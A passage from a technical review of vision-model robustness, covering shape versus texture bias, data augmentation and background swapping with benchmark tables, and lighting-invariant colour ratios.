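Comparing the loss from shuffling with the loss from smoothing makes sense only if the two operations did similar damage. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, a bilateral filter with almost the same settings left 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left 18% of the shape. But those percentages come from different scales, so they don't show whether the damage was similar. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that shifting an image sideways by five pixels sharply lowers its shape score without making the object harder to identify.

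The proposed Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) is a common scale that estimates how much harder it is to tell the categories apart after an operation. The calculation has five steps.

1. Describe every image with a fixed formula that involves no learning. The image shrinks to 128 × 128 pixels and is treated as 21 overlapping regions: the whole, its quarters and its sixteenths. In each region, wavelets measure how strongly each colour channel varies at different positions and levels of detail. The sizes of these measurements form one long list of numbers.
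2. Using the unaltered images only, compress each list to at most 512 numbers. Then find the directions, at most 15, that best separate the 16 categories.
3. Place the altered images in the same space and compute the separability J = S_B / S_W. Here S_B = Σ n_k ‖μ_k − μ‖² is the spread of the category averages μ_k around the overall average μ, with n_k images in category k. S_W is the sum of squared distances between each image and its own category's average. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)
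4. Compute SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_clean. If separability falls from 2.0 to 1.5, for example, the index is 0.25.
5. Repeat this for many strengths of each operation, and compare the network's accuracy where the two operations have similar index values.

Jiang and colleagues weakened texture with Gaussian blur and shape with grid distortion, which warps the image smoothly. At similar index values, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy under blur than under grid distortion. They conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of Burgert and colleagues' conclusion.

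The matching explains only part of this reversal, because the operations changed too. Without matching, at one fixed setting of each operation, ResNet50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion. Three of the other four CNNs also lost more under blur, while EfficientNet lost slightly less. Blur softens contours as well as textures, but the bilateral filter preserves contours. Distortion bends an object without disconnecting its parts, which a 6 × 6 shuffle separates.

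The handcrafted features may also bias the result towards texture. They record where in the image each variation occurs, so bending an outline can change them greatly even if a CNN, which tolerates small shifts, still recognises the object. The index would then overstate the damage from distortion. Blur preserves the coarse measurements, which may keep the categories separate in the wavelet space even when the network has lost the fine detail it needs. The index would then understate the damage from blur. Both errors would make the network look more dependent on texture. Computing the index for the five-pixel shift would be a simple way to check for the first error.

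Overfitting may also exaggerate the drop in J. The method uses 800 images, each described by up to 512 numbers, to find the directions that best separate the categories, and then measures the clean separability on those same images. With so few images, even randomly assigned categories would separate quite well, so J could fall on any images that differ from those used for fitting, even if no information about the category were lost. Jiang and colleagues found broadly similar trends with three other measures of separability, and they state that the conclusion depends on their operations and reference features. Repeating the comparison with several kinds of features, or with human accuracy as the scale, would make it more convincing.

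The two studies' findings are more similar than their titles suggest. In both, removing colour hurt performance less than disrupting shape or texture, and CNNs depended heavily on fine local detail. Whether an eye, a wrinkle or a row of stripes counts as local shape or as texture depends partly on how the terms are defined, and so does the answer to whether models rely more on shape or texture.

### A redesigned benchmark

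*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds faults in both the images and the scoring of the original test. Because shape bias is a ratio, a network that names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores 80%, the same as one that names 80% and 20%. The ratio can also rise when a network gets worse at textures but no better at shapes. The original scoring also considers only the 16 test categories. When Kim and colleagues let CNNs choose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, the networks named the shape in 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%. Roughly three quarters of their answers were neither, so the shape bias describes only about a quarter of their decisions.

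REFINED-BIAS replaces the old conflict images with images that show shape and texture separately. It has ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten they recognise by texture, such as brain coral, with 300 images of each. In a study with 88 people, agreement was 0.98 for the new shapes and 0.80 for the new textures, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For the old conflict images, it was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

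The score uses the position of the correct label in the network's full ranking. If r_i is that position for image i among N images, then

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/r_i,

computed once for shapes and once for textures. A correct label in first place earns 1, in second place 1/2 and in hundredth place 0.01. Dividing the shape sensitivity by the sum of the two gives a preference, but the separate values remain visible.

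By this measure, a standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, almost exactly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the old images. Among 32 versions of ResNet-50 with different training, the more accurate ones tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reported that adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand tiny pixel changes designed to fool it, produces a shape bias. Results on the old conflict images also show this, but REFINED-BIAS shows no increase in sensitivity to either cue.

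The balance of 0.49 depends on which categories went into the benchmark, because the shapes and the textures belong to different classes. CNNs were still more accurate on the textures, naming 63% of them on average and 46% of the shapes. Kim and colleagues also validated the benchmark partly by checking that shape-focused training methods scored as expected, which is weaker evidence than an independent measure. But the case for reporting two sensitivities instead of one ratio does not depend on these choices.

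### Recognising the whole shape

None of these scores establishes that a network uses the arrangement of an object's parts, because it might do well on "shape" by recognising a single part, such as an ear. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, isolate the arrangement with picture puzzles. Each puzzle has 16 square pieces that form, say, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. An image generator makes both pictures at once by calculating a correction for each arrangement at every step of turning noise into a picture, then applying the two together so that the same pieces end up forming both animals.

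A network earns a point only if it names both pictures correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed about once in 81 attempts. Networks that see only small patches scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so clues at the joins between pieces are not enough to solve the puzzles. ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. Two transformers of the same size had almost the same ImageNet accuracy (76% and 75%), but the one trained on class labels scored 23.6% and the one trained on images paired with text scored 77.8%.

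Doshi and colleagues blocked communication between distant parts of the image in one high-scoring transformer. The score collapsed when they did this in the network's middle layers. Blocking communication between neighbouring parts had little effect.

Training on stylised images and adversarial training both greatly raised shape bias but barely changed the puzzle score. Both methods seem to make networks rely less on texture without teaching them to recognise how the parts fit together. The puzzles are all generated paintings on grey backgrounds, so it is not yet clear how far the scores carry over to cluttered photographs.

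### Does shape bias improve robustness?

Geirhos and colleagues argued that relying on shape should make a network more robust, because noise, rain and snow disturb textures more than outlines. Training on ordinary and stylised images together reduced the error score on ImageNet-C, a set of images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, from 76.7 to 69.3. But the network trained on stylised images alone scored 77.3, despite having a much stronger shape bias than the ordinary network. It did better than the ordinary network on noise, but worse on most kinds of blur, changes in brightness and JPEG compression. Its lower accuracy on clean images (60.2%, against 76.1%) was part of the problem.

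Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two explanations. They trained versions of a smaller ResNet on 20 ImageNet classes, some of them using edge maps, which are black-and-white outlines without texture. All versions also trained on ordinary photographs and reached about 87% accuracy on clean images. If robustness came from attention to shape, training on edge maps should improve it at least as much as training on the painted styles.

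| Added training images | Answers by shape (of 100 conflict images) | Answers by texture (of 100) | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

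Training with edge maps made the network choose shape more often than training with stylised photographs did, but left it slightly less robust than training with no additions. The most robust version had one of the weakest preferences for shape. Every version trained with styles was more robust than every version trained without them. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings.

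Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylisation helps by showing the network the same objects in many appearances, and that shape bias is a by-product. They also found that ordinary networks already have features that survive blurring but give them little weight. When they used blurred training images to adjust only the settings that rescale features between layers, leaving the filters fixed, accuracy under Gaussian blur rose from 43% to 77%.

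In more recent work by Kihara and colleagues, two kinds of training improved a classifier's use of shape by about the same amount but had opposite effects on its robustness to noise. They trained one classifier to imitate a network that had learned from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness and so responds mainly to edges. They trained another to imitate a network that had learned from edge drawings. Both improved by just over four percentage points on sketches. Under fine-grained noise, the ordinary classifier lost 29.6 points of accuracy, the event-trained one about 12 and the edge-trained one 35.5. The event-trained classifier also lost 4.2 points on clean images.

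Comparisons across many networks do not consistently show that greater shape bias improves performance. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) found that accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images falls steadily as shape bias rises, and that the networks most resistant to adversarial changes have a shape bias near 0.5. Kim and colleagues found the same decline in accuracy when they varied the training of a single architecture, but accuracy rose with shape bias when they varied the architecture and kept the training fixed.

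The puzzle score is a better predictor than shape bias. Across Doshi and colleagues' 86 models, it had a correlation of 0.81 with robustness to noise, against 0.62 for shape bias. With Xiao and colleagues' test of reliance on the foreground over the background, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.32. Recognising whole shapes may protect a network from misleading backgrounds in a way that avoiding texture alone does not. But many of the top-scoring models also had far larger training datasets than the others, which could independently improve all of these scores.

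Shape reliance and robustness can rise together. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025) trained networks on a schedule that imitates how a child's sharpness of vision, sensitivity to contrast and colour vision mature. These networks relied on shape more than any reported before, and they were more robust to corruption and adversarial changes. Because the schedule also varies the blur, contrast and colour of the training images, the study doesn't establish whether either effect causes the other.

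### Choosing cues for a detector

A detector may use different cues to classify an object and to locate it. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether a simple readout of a transformer's internal features can distinguish an object from its background. After training on natural photographs, the readout worked almost as well when random textures or colours filled both the object and the background. Many transformers therefore carry information about an object's location that does not depend on its surface texture or colour, whichever cues they use to classify it.

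*Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) argues for correcting reliance on texture where it causes errors, rather than making networks as shape-biased as possible. Kihara and colleagues' results show that a general correction can worsen performance on other tasks. On 12 of 19 other classification tasks, a network trained on both ordinary and stylised images did worse than one trained only on ordinary images.

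The correction makes sense for bare metal parts on a factory line, because they have little texture and their appearance changes with every reflection. *Shape-biased Texture Agnostic Representations for Improved Textureless and Metallic Object Detection* (2024) trains detectors for them on synthetic images in which each object has a random texture. The trained models ignore colour and texture, so they can find parts whose colour was unknown in advance.

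## What does data augmentation teach a model?

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, usually with their labels unchanged. The alterations can be random textures, painted styles or new backgrounds, but random crops, mirror images, small rotations and changes in brightness are more common. If an engineer adds darkened copies of car photographs and labels them "car", a network can lower its training error by ignoring the darkness. What the network learns depends on which changes the engineer picks, how strong they are and whether the labels are still correct.

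### Averaging over altered copies

Let ℓ(f(x), y) be the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output f(x) is when the correct label is y. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over m images. Augmentation replaces each image's loss with an average over random changes T:

L_aug = (1/m) Σ_i E_T[ ℓ(f(T(x_i)), y_i) ],

where E_T means the average over the changes that the engineer has chosen to sample. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The geometry of invariant learning*, call this the orbit-averaged loss, since mathematicians call the set of all altered versions of an image its orbit. No computer can average over every possible crop or brightness, so training draws a few changes at random for each image, often only one at a time.

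This loss encourages invariance indirectly, by training the network to predict the same label for every copy. Suppose there are two classes, and a network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 in a bright copy and 0.5 in a dark copy. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, which averages 0.40 over the two copies. A network that gave 0.67 to both copies would also average 0.40, even though its output would not depend on the lighting.

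A consistency penalty separates these two networks by comparing the outputs for two versions of one image:

L = L_aug + λ E[ D(f(T(x)), f(T′(x))) ],

where D measures how far apart the two outputs are and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. In the example it is 0.44 for the first network (averaged over both orders of comparison) and zero for the second. The penalty makes no use of the label, so a network that gave the same answer for every image would also score zero. The ordinary loss therefore has to stay in the objective.

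Botev, Bauer and De (2022), in *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning*, measured the penalty's effect on accuracy. Their ImageNet classifier reached 78.2% with one altered copy per image at each training step, 79.3% with eight copies, and 80.1% with eight copies and the penalty. They also trained a version that averaged the network's raw scores over the eight copies and computed a single loss from the average. Its accuracy on single test images fell to 69.6%, because only the average had to be right and the predictions for individual copies could differ freely. Adding the penalty to this version raised its accuracy to 80.4%.

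Penalizing a detector for any difference between its outputs on an image and an augmented copy would be wrong when the augmentation moves the object, because the box should move too. *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021) avoids this problem by comparing the losses on the two images instead of the outputs. Each loss measures the error against that image's own correct answer, so the method also works when augmentation changes the answer.

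### Only the changes in training

If training rotates images by up to 15 degrees, the augmented loss has no term for an image rotated by 90 degrees. Two networks that differ only in how they treat such images have the same loss and the same consistency penalty. A network may handle larger rotations, but the objective does not require it to. Even within the sampled range, a network may fail on new images, because a low average loss over the training set allows exceptions.

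Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2026), in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, tested how far such training carries over, using point clouds, the sets of 3D points that laser scanners record. They retrained ten networks with a penalty that compared each clean object with separate rotated, noisy and partly hidden copies, then tested them on 15 kinds of corruption from a separately designed benchmark. Accuracy rose by an average of 10.5 percentage points on occlusion and 13.4 points on simulated laser scans, both of which resemble the training changes. The gains did not spread to other families of corruption. For one network, average accuracy over all 15 kinds fell from 80.6% to 78.8%.

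A control with the altered copies but no penalty showed that the copies produced the gains. The penalty limited the damage that augmentation did elsewhere. Chowdhury and colleagues also tested networks with rotation invariance built into their design. In two of them, internal features barely changed under rotation, but these networks as a group were among the most sensitive to noise on four of the five datasets.

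Sampling a wider range of changes makes it harder for a model to memorise individual images, but large changes also make the training images unlike those the model will meet in use. Bouyahia and colleagues derive an upper limit on the gap between a model's error on its augmented training data and its error on new, unaltered data. The limit depends on the largest change that the augmentation can make to an input.

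### When the label stops being true

Data augmentation relies on the label still being correct after the image is altered. Bouyahia and colleagues note that a half-turn makes a handwritten 6 into a 9, and that a large shift can push an object out of the picture. Recolouring a red traffic light without changing its label would train a detector to make a dangerous mistake.

Cropping causes subtler errors. The standard recipe for ImageNet cuts out a random rectangle, which may cover as little as 8% of the picture, and enlarges it to full size. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) explain that a crop of a car may show only a wheel. The label is still "car", but the image now looks like a typical example of ImageNet's separate class "wheel", and a network trained on such crops starts to label wheels "car". Similarly,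 a crop from a picture labelled "academic gown" may contain only the flat cap that graduates wear with it, so training on the crop can strengthen a spurious correlation between the cap and the gown's label.

### Helping some classes and harming others

Earlier work had found that strong cropping improves average accuracy on ImageNet but lowers accuracy on some classes by as much as 20 percentage points. Kirichenko and colleagues show that faulty labels explain much of these losses. Many ImageNet pictures contain several objects or fit several classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", but only one answer counts as correct under the original labels. With those labels, accuracy on 83 classes was more than 4 points lower under the strongest cropping than at the best cropping strength for each class. When any plausible label counted as correct, the number fell to 37, and no class lost more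 than 11 points. Some small losses would appear by chance, since the comparison uses each class's best result.

Data augmentation still harms some classes. Among the most affected classes, about 53% of the confusions were between similar things, such as a frying pan and a wok. Another 21% were between things that often appear together, 16% were between classes with nearly the same meaning, and 10% were between unrelated things, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

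Stopping augmentation for the classes that suffer made results worse. If crops of cars reduce accuracy on "wheel", the car crops need to change. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore looked for the classes that the network incorrectly predicted more often under strong cropping, and used milder crops for 50 of them.

| Cropping in training | Accuracy, all 1,000 classes | Accuracy, 50 most harmed classes |
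|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% |
| Mild for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% |
| Strong, but none for harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% |
| Strong, but milder for 50 classes named too often | 76.7% | 56.3% |

The targeted policy recovered nearly half of the loss and barely lowered the average. The 50 classes were chosen from errors on the same validation images used to measure the result, so the improvement may be slightly smaller on new images.

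It is less clear how often augmentation widens the differences in accuracy between classes. In *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation*, Jiang, Ban and Weng (2024) compared the spread of class accuracies with and without random cropping. With cropping, the spread was 0.5 to 1.0 points larger on four datasets, which is close to the variation between settings, and 3.0 points smaller on ImageNet. They argue that maximising average accuracy generally leads to unequal class accuracies, and that augmentation can worsen this inequality but does not create it.

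Augmentation may be especially likely to harm classes with few training images. *When Generative Augmentation Hurts* (2026) trained classifiers to recognise pet breeds, using far fewer images of some breeds than others. Traditional augmentation widened the accuracy gap between common and rare breeds by 15.7%, from 12.8 points to about 14.8. Images from a small generator widened it by 20.7%, while images from a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, a much larger generator, narrowed it by 13.1%. A detector's average precision over all classes would hide effects like these, so engineers need to check each class separately.

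### Swapping the background

Crops and brightness changes leave most objects in their usual surroundings, so the background still predicts the class. Background swapping breaks that link directly. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, automate the process in a method called AutoBackSwap:

1. A person marks the object in a few hundred images, using a coarse grid of 16 × 16 cells. For the main experiment, one annotator marked 287 images in just over four hours.
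2. A small network learns from these grids to find the object in every training image.
3. The software cuts the object out. It uses one threshold to keep the old background out of the cut-out and another to keep pieces of the object out of the background.
4. An image-completion network fills the hole that the object left.
5. The software rotates, resizes and shifts the object, then pastes it onto a random background. To choose one, it picks a class at random and then takes a background from that class's images.
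6. An ordinary classifier trains on the results, each with the label of the pasted object.

Objects of every class now appear equally often on each class's backgrounds. In the earlier log-odds calculation, the weight of the background cue falls to zero, and using the background no longer reduces the loss in ordinary training.

### Results on Waterbirds

The main test used Waterbirds, a standard dataset for testing reliance on spurious backgrounds. Its creators cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of land or water. The task is to classify each bird as a landbird or a waterbird. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's lowest accuracy across these four groups.

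Roder and Schweighofer trained every method twice, once on the full set and once without the 240 counterexamples. "Heavy augmentation" adds colour changes and two ways of mixing images to the usual crops and mirror images. Group DRO minimises the loss on the worst combination, and CORAL makes the statistics of the network's features similar across backgrounds. DFR and AFR retrain only the last layer, DFR on a balanced set of images and AFR with extra weight on images that the first network got wrong. Chang and colleagues' 2021 method also replaces foregrounds and backgrounds, but it needs an exact object outline for every training image. The last three rows show large pretrained models that were not trained on the task, so removing the counterexamples does not affect their scores.

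| Method | Worst group, full set (%) | Overall, full set (%) | Worst group, no counterexamples (%) | Overall, no counterexamples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 74.9 | 93.6 | 33.4 | 68.4 |
| ERM with heavy augmentation | 74.3 | 87.4 | 15.9 | 61.5 |
| DFR | 90.7 | 94.3 | 15.1 | 60.1 |
| AFR | 78.6 | 88.5 | 22.2 | 64.2 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 94.8 | 27.6 | 65.3 |
| CORAL | 78.4 | 93.6 | 22.0 | 65.0 |
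| Chang and colleagues | 85.7 | 95.7 | 79.1 | 91.4 |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 95.1 |
| SAM 3 | 38.0 | 64.1 | same | same |
| CLIP | 31.5 | 60.0 | same | same |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.6 | 86.5 | same | same |

Without counterexamples, Group DRO has only two combinations to balance, and a classifier that uses only the background gets both right. DFR has the same problem, and its worst-group accuracy fell from 90.7% to 15.1%. AutoBackSwap lost less than one point because it makes its own counterexamples. With a transformer as the classifier, it scored 89.8% without counterexamples, compared with 45.5% for the method by Chang and colleagues.

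Heavy augmentation roughly halved the score of ordinary training, which Roder and Schweighofer had not expected. They suspect, but did not test, that it strengthened the reliance on backgrounds. This is plausible because CutMix, one of the mixing methods, pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to area, so a rectangle of empty lake still counts as partly "waterbird". *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) cites a related finding that crops and image mixing made it easier for networks to tell which dataset a picture came from.

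The pretrained models' low scores are harder to interpret. CLIP picked the class name that best matched the image, and SAM 3, a segmentation model, picked the name for which it marked the largest area. "Landbird" and "waterbird" are unusual names that group many species, so some errors may come from these names rather than the background. Qwen3-VL, which can follow written instructions, did much better when prompted to ignore the background.

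### Does the remedy imitate the test?

Waterbirds and AutoBackSwap's training images are both made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. Familiarity with pasted images cannot explain AutoBackSwap's lead, since all the trained methods learned from Waterbirds composites. But the method generates landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, which are exactly the test's difficult cases. "No counterexamples" therefore describes only the images given to the method, because the images it generated to train the classifier included counterexamples.

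Roder and Schweighofer also used two datasets in which an image generator drew each scene whole, so nothing in the test images is pasted in. Spawrious has four dog breeds in six settings, such as desert, snow and jungle. In its one-to-one tests, nine in ten training images of a breed share one background, and the rest show a background common to all the breeds. In the many-to-many tests, each breed has two backgrounds in training and swaps them with other breeds at test time. Roder and Schweighofer's own dataset, Spurious Vehicles, does the same with four types of vehicle in urban, highway, rural and off-road scenes. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

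| Method | One-to-one: easy | medium | hard | Many-to-many: easy | medium | hard | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.1 | 34.5 | 71.7 | 81.1 | 50.7 | 51.3 | 9.5 |
| Heavy augmentation | 31.6 | 11.3 | 25.9 | 50.9 | 28.5 | 19.6 | 2.1 |
| DFR | 89.6 | 45.2 | 64.5 | 75.8 | 49.8 | 39.1 | 9.2 |
| AFR | 83.8 | 31.7 | 54.7 | 71.4 | 40.4 | 41.3 | 0.1 |
| Group DRO | 91.9 | 54.9 | 80.1 | 77.6 | 47.3 | 47.1 | 4.8 |
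| CORAL | 91.3 | 43.0 | 71.0 | 81.4 | 54.0 | 49.8 | 4.7 |
| Chang and colleagues | 93.3 | 70.4 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 77.8 | 66.7 | 87.5 |
| AutoBackSwap | 88.9 | 72.5 | 81.4 | 92.6 | 78.0 | 64.3 | 87.2 |
| SAM 3 | 59.9 | 51.4 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 51.2 | 64.0 | – |
| CLIP | 79.6 | 90.3 | 79.6 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 79.9 | – |
| Qwen3-VL | 72.8 | 85.7 | 73.4 | 85.7 | 81.8 | 73.8 | – |

The benefit therefore extends to images made without pasting. On the vehicles, most methods scored far below the 25% that guessing would give, as one would expect of classifiers that rely on the scene when the scenes have been swapped. But AutoBackSwap did no better than ordinary training on the easiest Spawrious test, and CLIP beat every trained method on three of the six tests. Roder and Schweighofer attribute CLIP's success to the many dog pictures in its training data.

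All three benchmarks also resemble the remedy in that their test backgrounds are of the same types as the training backgrounds, only behind different objects, and none of them tests on unaltered photographs. A camera in a new place records scenery, lighting and viewing angles that swapping backgrounds within the training set cannot supply. Roder and Schweighofer also tuned the settings of all the methods partly by worst-group accuracy on validation images, using the version of Waterbirds with counterexamples. An engineer without counterexamples could not do this. The improvement on swapped backgrounds was much smaller in the retraining test in *ContextShift*, which used real photographs and a detector.

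### Bad cut-outs and missing context

Errors in cutting out the object reduce accuracy more than errors in filling the hole. When Roder and Schweighofer marked only the grid cells that lay wholly inside the bird, accuracy dropped sharply, presumably because the cut-outs lost parts such as beaks and feet. Marking every cell that touched the bird did little harm. For the vehicles, exact outlines raised worst-group accuracy from 87.2% to 90.1%. Filling the hole with scrambled pixels or the image's average colour, instead of a generated background, lowered accuracy on Waterbirds by only about two points.

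Cut-out software also fails on some images. As a result, *ForAug* (2025), which likewise recombines objects and backgrounds, has slightly fewer training images than the original dataset. When Roder and Schweighofer used SAM 3 to outline the Spawrious dogs, it failed to find the dog in fewer than 0.1% of images, mostly those where the dog was tiny and far away. That loss is negligible, but a road scene may contain many tiny, distant objects, and discarding them would remove the hardest cases to detect.

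Random backgrounds also remove useful context. The three benchmarks cannot measure this drawback because their backgrounds are either uninformative or misleading, but Xiao and colleagues found it when they tested such training on ordinary photographs. It seems sensible to keep many unaltered images in the training set for a detector that has to find small or distant objects.

### Consistency training for detectors

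*Consistency Beyond Contrast* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines background swapping with a consistency penalty and applies both to GLIP and FIBER, two detectors that search for whatever a text describes. The software cuts objects out of about 250,000 images and pastes them onto backgrounds chosen from a set of 145,000 generated scenes showing seasons, skies and landscapes. The objects keep their original positions, so their bounding boxes remain correct. Each training batch contains several images with the same objects on different backgrounds.

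The penalty acts on the detector's internal features. Let f_ck be the feature vector for category c in the k-th image of a batch, and f̄_c the average of that category's vectors over the different backgrounds. With s for cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction, the penalty is the average over all c and k of

−log( exp s(f_ck, f̄_c) / Σ exp s(f_ck, f_c′k′) ),

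where the sum runs over every category and image in the batch. The penalty is small when a category's vectors lie close together and far from those of other categories. It therefore trains the detector to tell categories apart as well as to ignore backgrounds.

The table gives average precision on OmniLabel and D³, two benchmarks with free-form descriptions. The last column is for a version of D³ that includes each original image and three copies with new backgrounds.

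| Detector | OmniLabel | D³ | D³ with new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLIP | 19.3 | 19.1 | 16.8 |
| GLIP, swapped backgrounds | 24.8 | 23.2 | – |
| GLIP, swapped backgrounds and penalty | 32.2 | 30.0 | 29.6 |
| FIBER | 25.7 | 22.7 | 20.1 |
| FIBER, swapped backgrounds | 32.7 | 29.1 | – |
| FIBER, swapped backgrounds and penalty | 42.0 | 37.6 | 33.1 |

The penalty improved results more than the swapped images did, but it is uncertain how much of this gain comes from ignoring backgrounds. In a smaller experiment with FIBER, a simpler penalty that only pulled the vectors for one object together scored 30.2 on OmniLabel. The full penalty, which also separates the categories, scored 32.4, so separating them accounts for part of the gain.

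Li and colleagues say that their detectors stay stable when the background changes. This is true of GLIP, whose drop shrank from 2.3 points to 0.4 after the training. FIBER's drop grew from 2.6 points to 4.5, but stayed at about 12% of its score. The training made FIBER a much better detector on both sets of images but no less sensitive to the change of background. As with Waterbirds, the test also favours the remedy, because the same process generated the new backgrounds for training and testing.

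The quality of the cut-outs mattered even more here than in classification. Li and colleagues discarded any cut-out whose bounding box overlapped too little with the labelled box. When they pasted whole boxes instead of outlined objects, FIBER's score on OmniLabel fell to 23.3, below the 25.7 it had before any extra training. A pasted box includes some of the old background, which the detector can keep using as evidence.

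Software that repaints the background around an object often added new objects to the scene. An extra object matters little to a classifier that learns one label per image, but training penalises a detector for a false alarm when it correctly finds an unlabelled dog. Existing collections of backgrounds have the same problem. Li and colleagues found recognisable objects in 36% of a sample of 200 images from a collection that researchers often describe as free of foreground objects.

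## Can a detector be made insensitive to lighting?

Unlike a new background, a change of light alters almost every pixel in the image, including those on the object. On a matt surface, though, the change is fairly regular, because it mostly multiplies each colour channel by some factor. Engineers can therefore calculate quantities that stay the same when the light changes, in addition to showing a network many examples.

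### Ratios that cancel the light

For a matt surface, the value that a camera records at pixel p in colour channel C (red, green or blue) is roughly

C_p = m_p × e_C × ρ_C,p.

Here ρ_C,p is the surface's reflectance in channel C, and e_C is the strength of the light in that channel. The shading m_p depends on the angle between the surface and the light, and is the same for all three channels.

Take two neighbouring surfaces that face the light, with reflectances (0.6, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.2) in red, green and blue. Under white light of strength 1, the camera records these same numbers. Under an orange light of (1, 0.7, 0.4), it records (0.6, 0.14, 0.04) and (0.2, 0.28, 0.08). The cross-colour ratio compares two channels at two pixels:

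M = R₁G₂ / (R₂G₁).

The ratio is (0.6 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.2) = 6 in white light and (0.6 × 0.28) / (0.2 × 0.14) = 6 in orange light.

Yang, Chen and Yang (2025) write out the general case in *Learning Physics-Informed Color-Aware Transforms for Low-Light Image Enhancement*. The light's strength in each channel and the shading at each pixel appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they cancel and only reflectances remain. The simpler ratio R₁/R₂ cancels the light but not the shading, and R₁/G₁ cancels the shading but not the colour of the light.

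Taking logarithms turns the ratio into subtraction, which a convolutional network can do easily:

log M = (log R₁ − log R₂) − (log G₁ − log G₂).

The ratio also discards information about the object. It equals 1 inside any evenly coloured patch, whether red or green. At an object's outline, it depends on the background. If the first surface sits against a grey one of (0.4, 0.4, 0.4), the ratio is 3 instead of 6, so a feature unaffected by lighting can still change with the background.

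### Where the ratio breaks

The calculation assumes matt surfaces, light of the same colour at both pixels, and a camera whose pixel values are proportional to the light it receives. The table shows the formula's results for the same two surfaces when these assumptions hold and when they fail.

| Situation | First surface (R, G) | Second surface (R, G) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange light | 0.60, 0.14 | 0.20, 0.28 | 6 |
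| Orange light, second surface tilted to receive half as much | 0.60, 0.14 | 0.10, 0.14 | 6 |
| Second surface in shadow, with only blue skylight of (0.3, 0.4, 0.6) | 0.60, 0.14 | 0.06, 0.16 | 11.4 |
| White light, with a white highlight adding 0.3 to the first surface | 0.90, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.40 | 3.6 |
| Orange light three times as strong, sensor limit of 1 | 1.00, 0.42 | 0.60, 0.84 | 3.3 |
| Orange light at a hundredth of its strength, in steps of 1/255 | 2 steps, 0 steps | 1 step, 1 step | undefined |

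A shadow that only darkens a surface causes no problem, because the darkening cancels out. But outdoor shadows are often bluer than sunlit areas, and an evenly painted wall would then show a false edge where the shadow begins. The same problem occurs on streets at night where light from two different lamps meets.

Dark pixels are the hardest to handle because their values are tiny. Sensor noise that would be invisible in daylight can change such a value by a factor of several, and the ratio changes with it. Yang and colleagues multiply their ratios by a factor that shrinks towards zero in dark pixels, which reduces the effect of the noise but makes the result depend on brightness again.

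Real camera channels overlap, so light of one colour leaks into the channels for other colours. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *RAWild*, put this leakage at no more than 10% to 20% of the main channel, whereas the factor that multiplies each channel can vary threefold or more across lights and sensors. Multiplying each channel by its own factor is therefore a reasonable first approximation of a change in lighting.

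### Changing the colours in training

The most common remedy is colour jitter, which randomly alters the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of training images. Changing the brightness imitates a stronger or weaker light, but a hue shift differs from the effect of a coloured light. Rotating all hues by a third of the colour circle changes the first surface from (0.6, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.6, 0.2) and the second from (0.2, 0.4, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.2, 0.4). The cross-colour ratio falls from 6 to 1/6, whereas any single lamp would leave it at 6.

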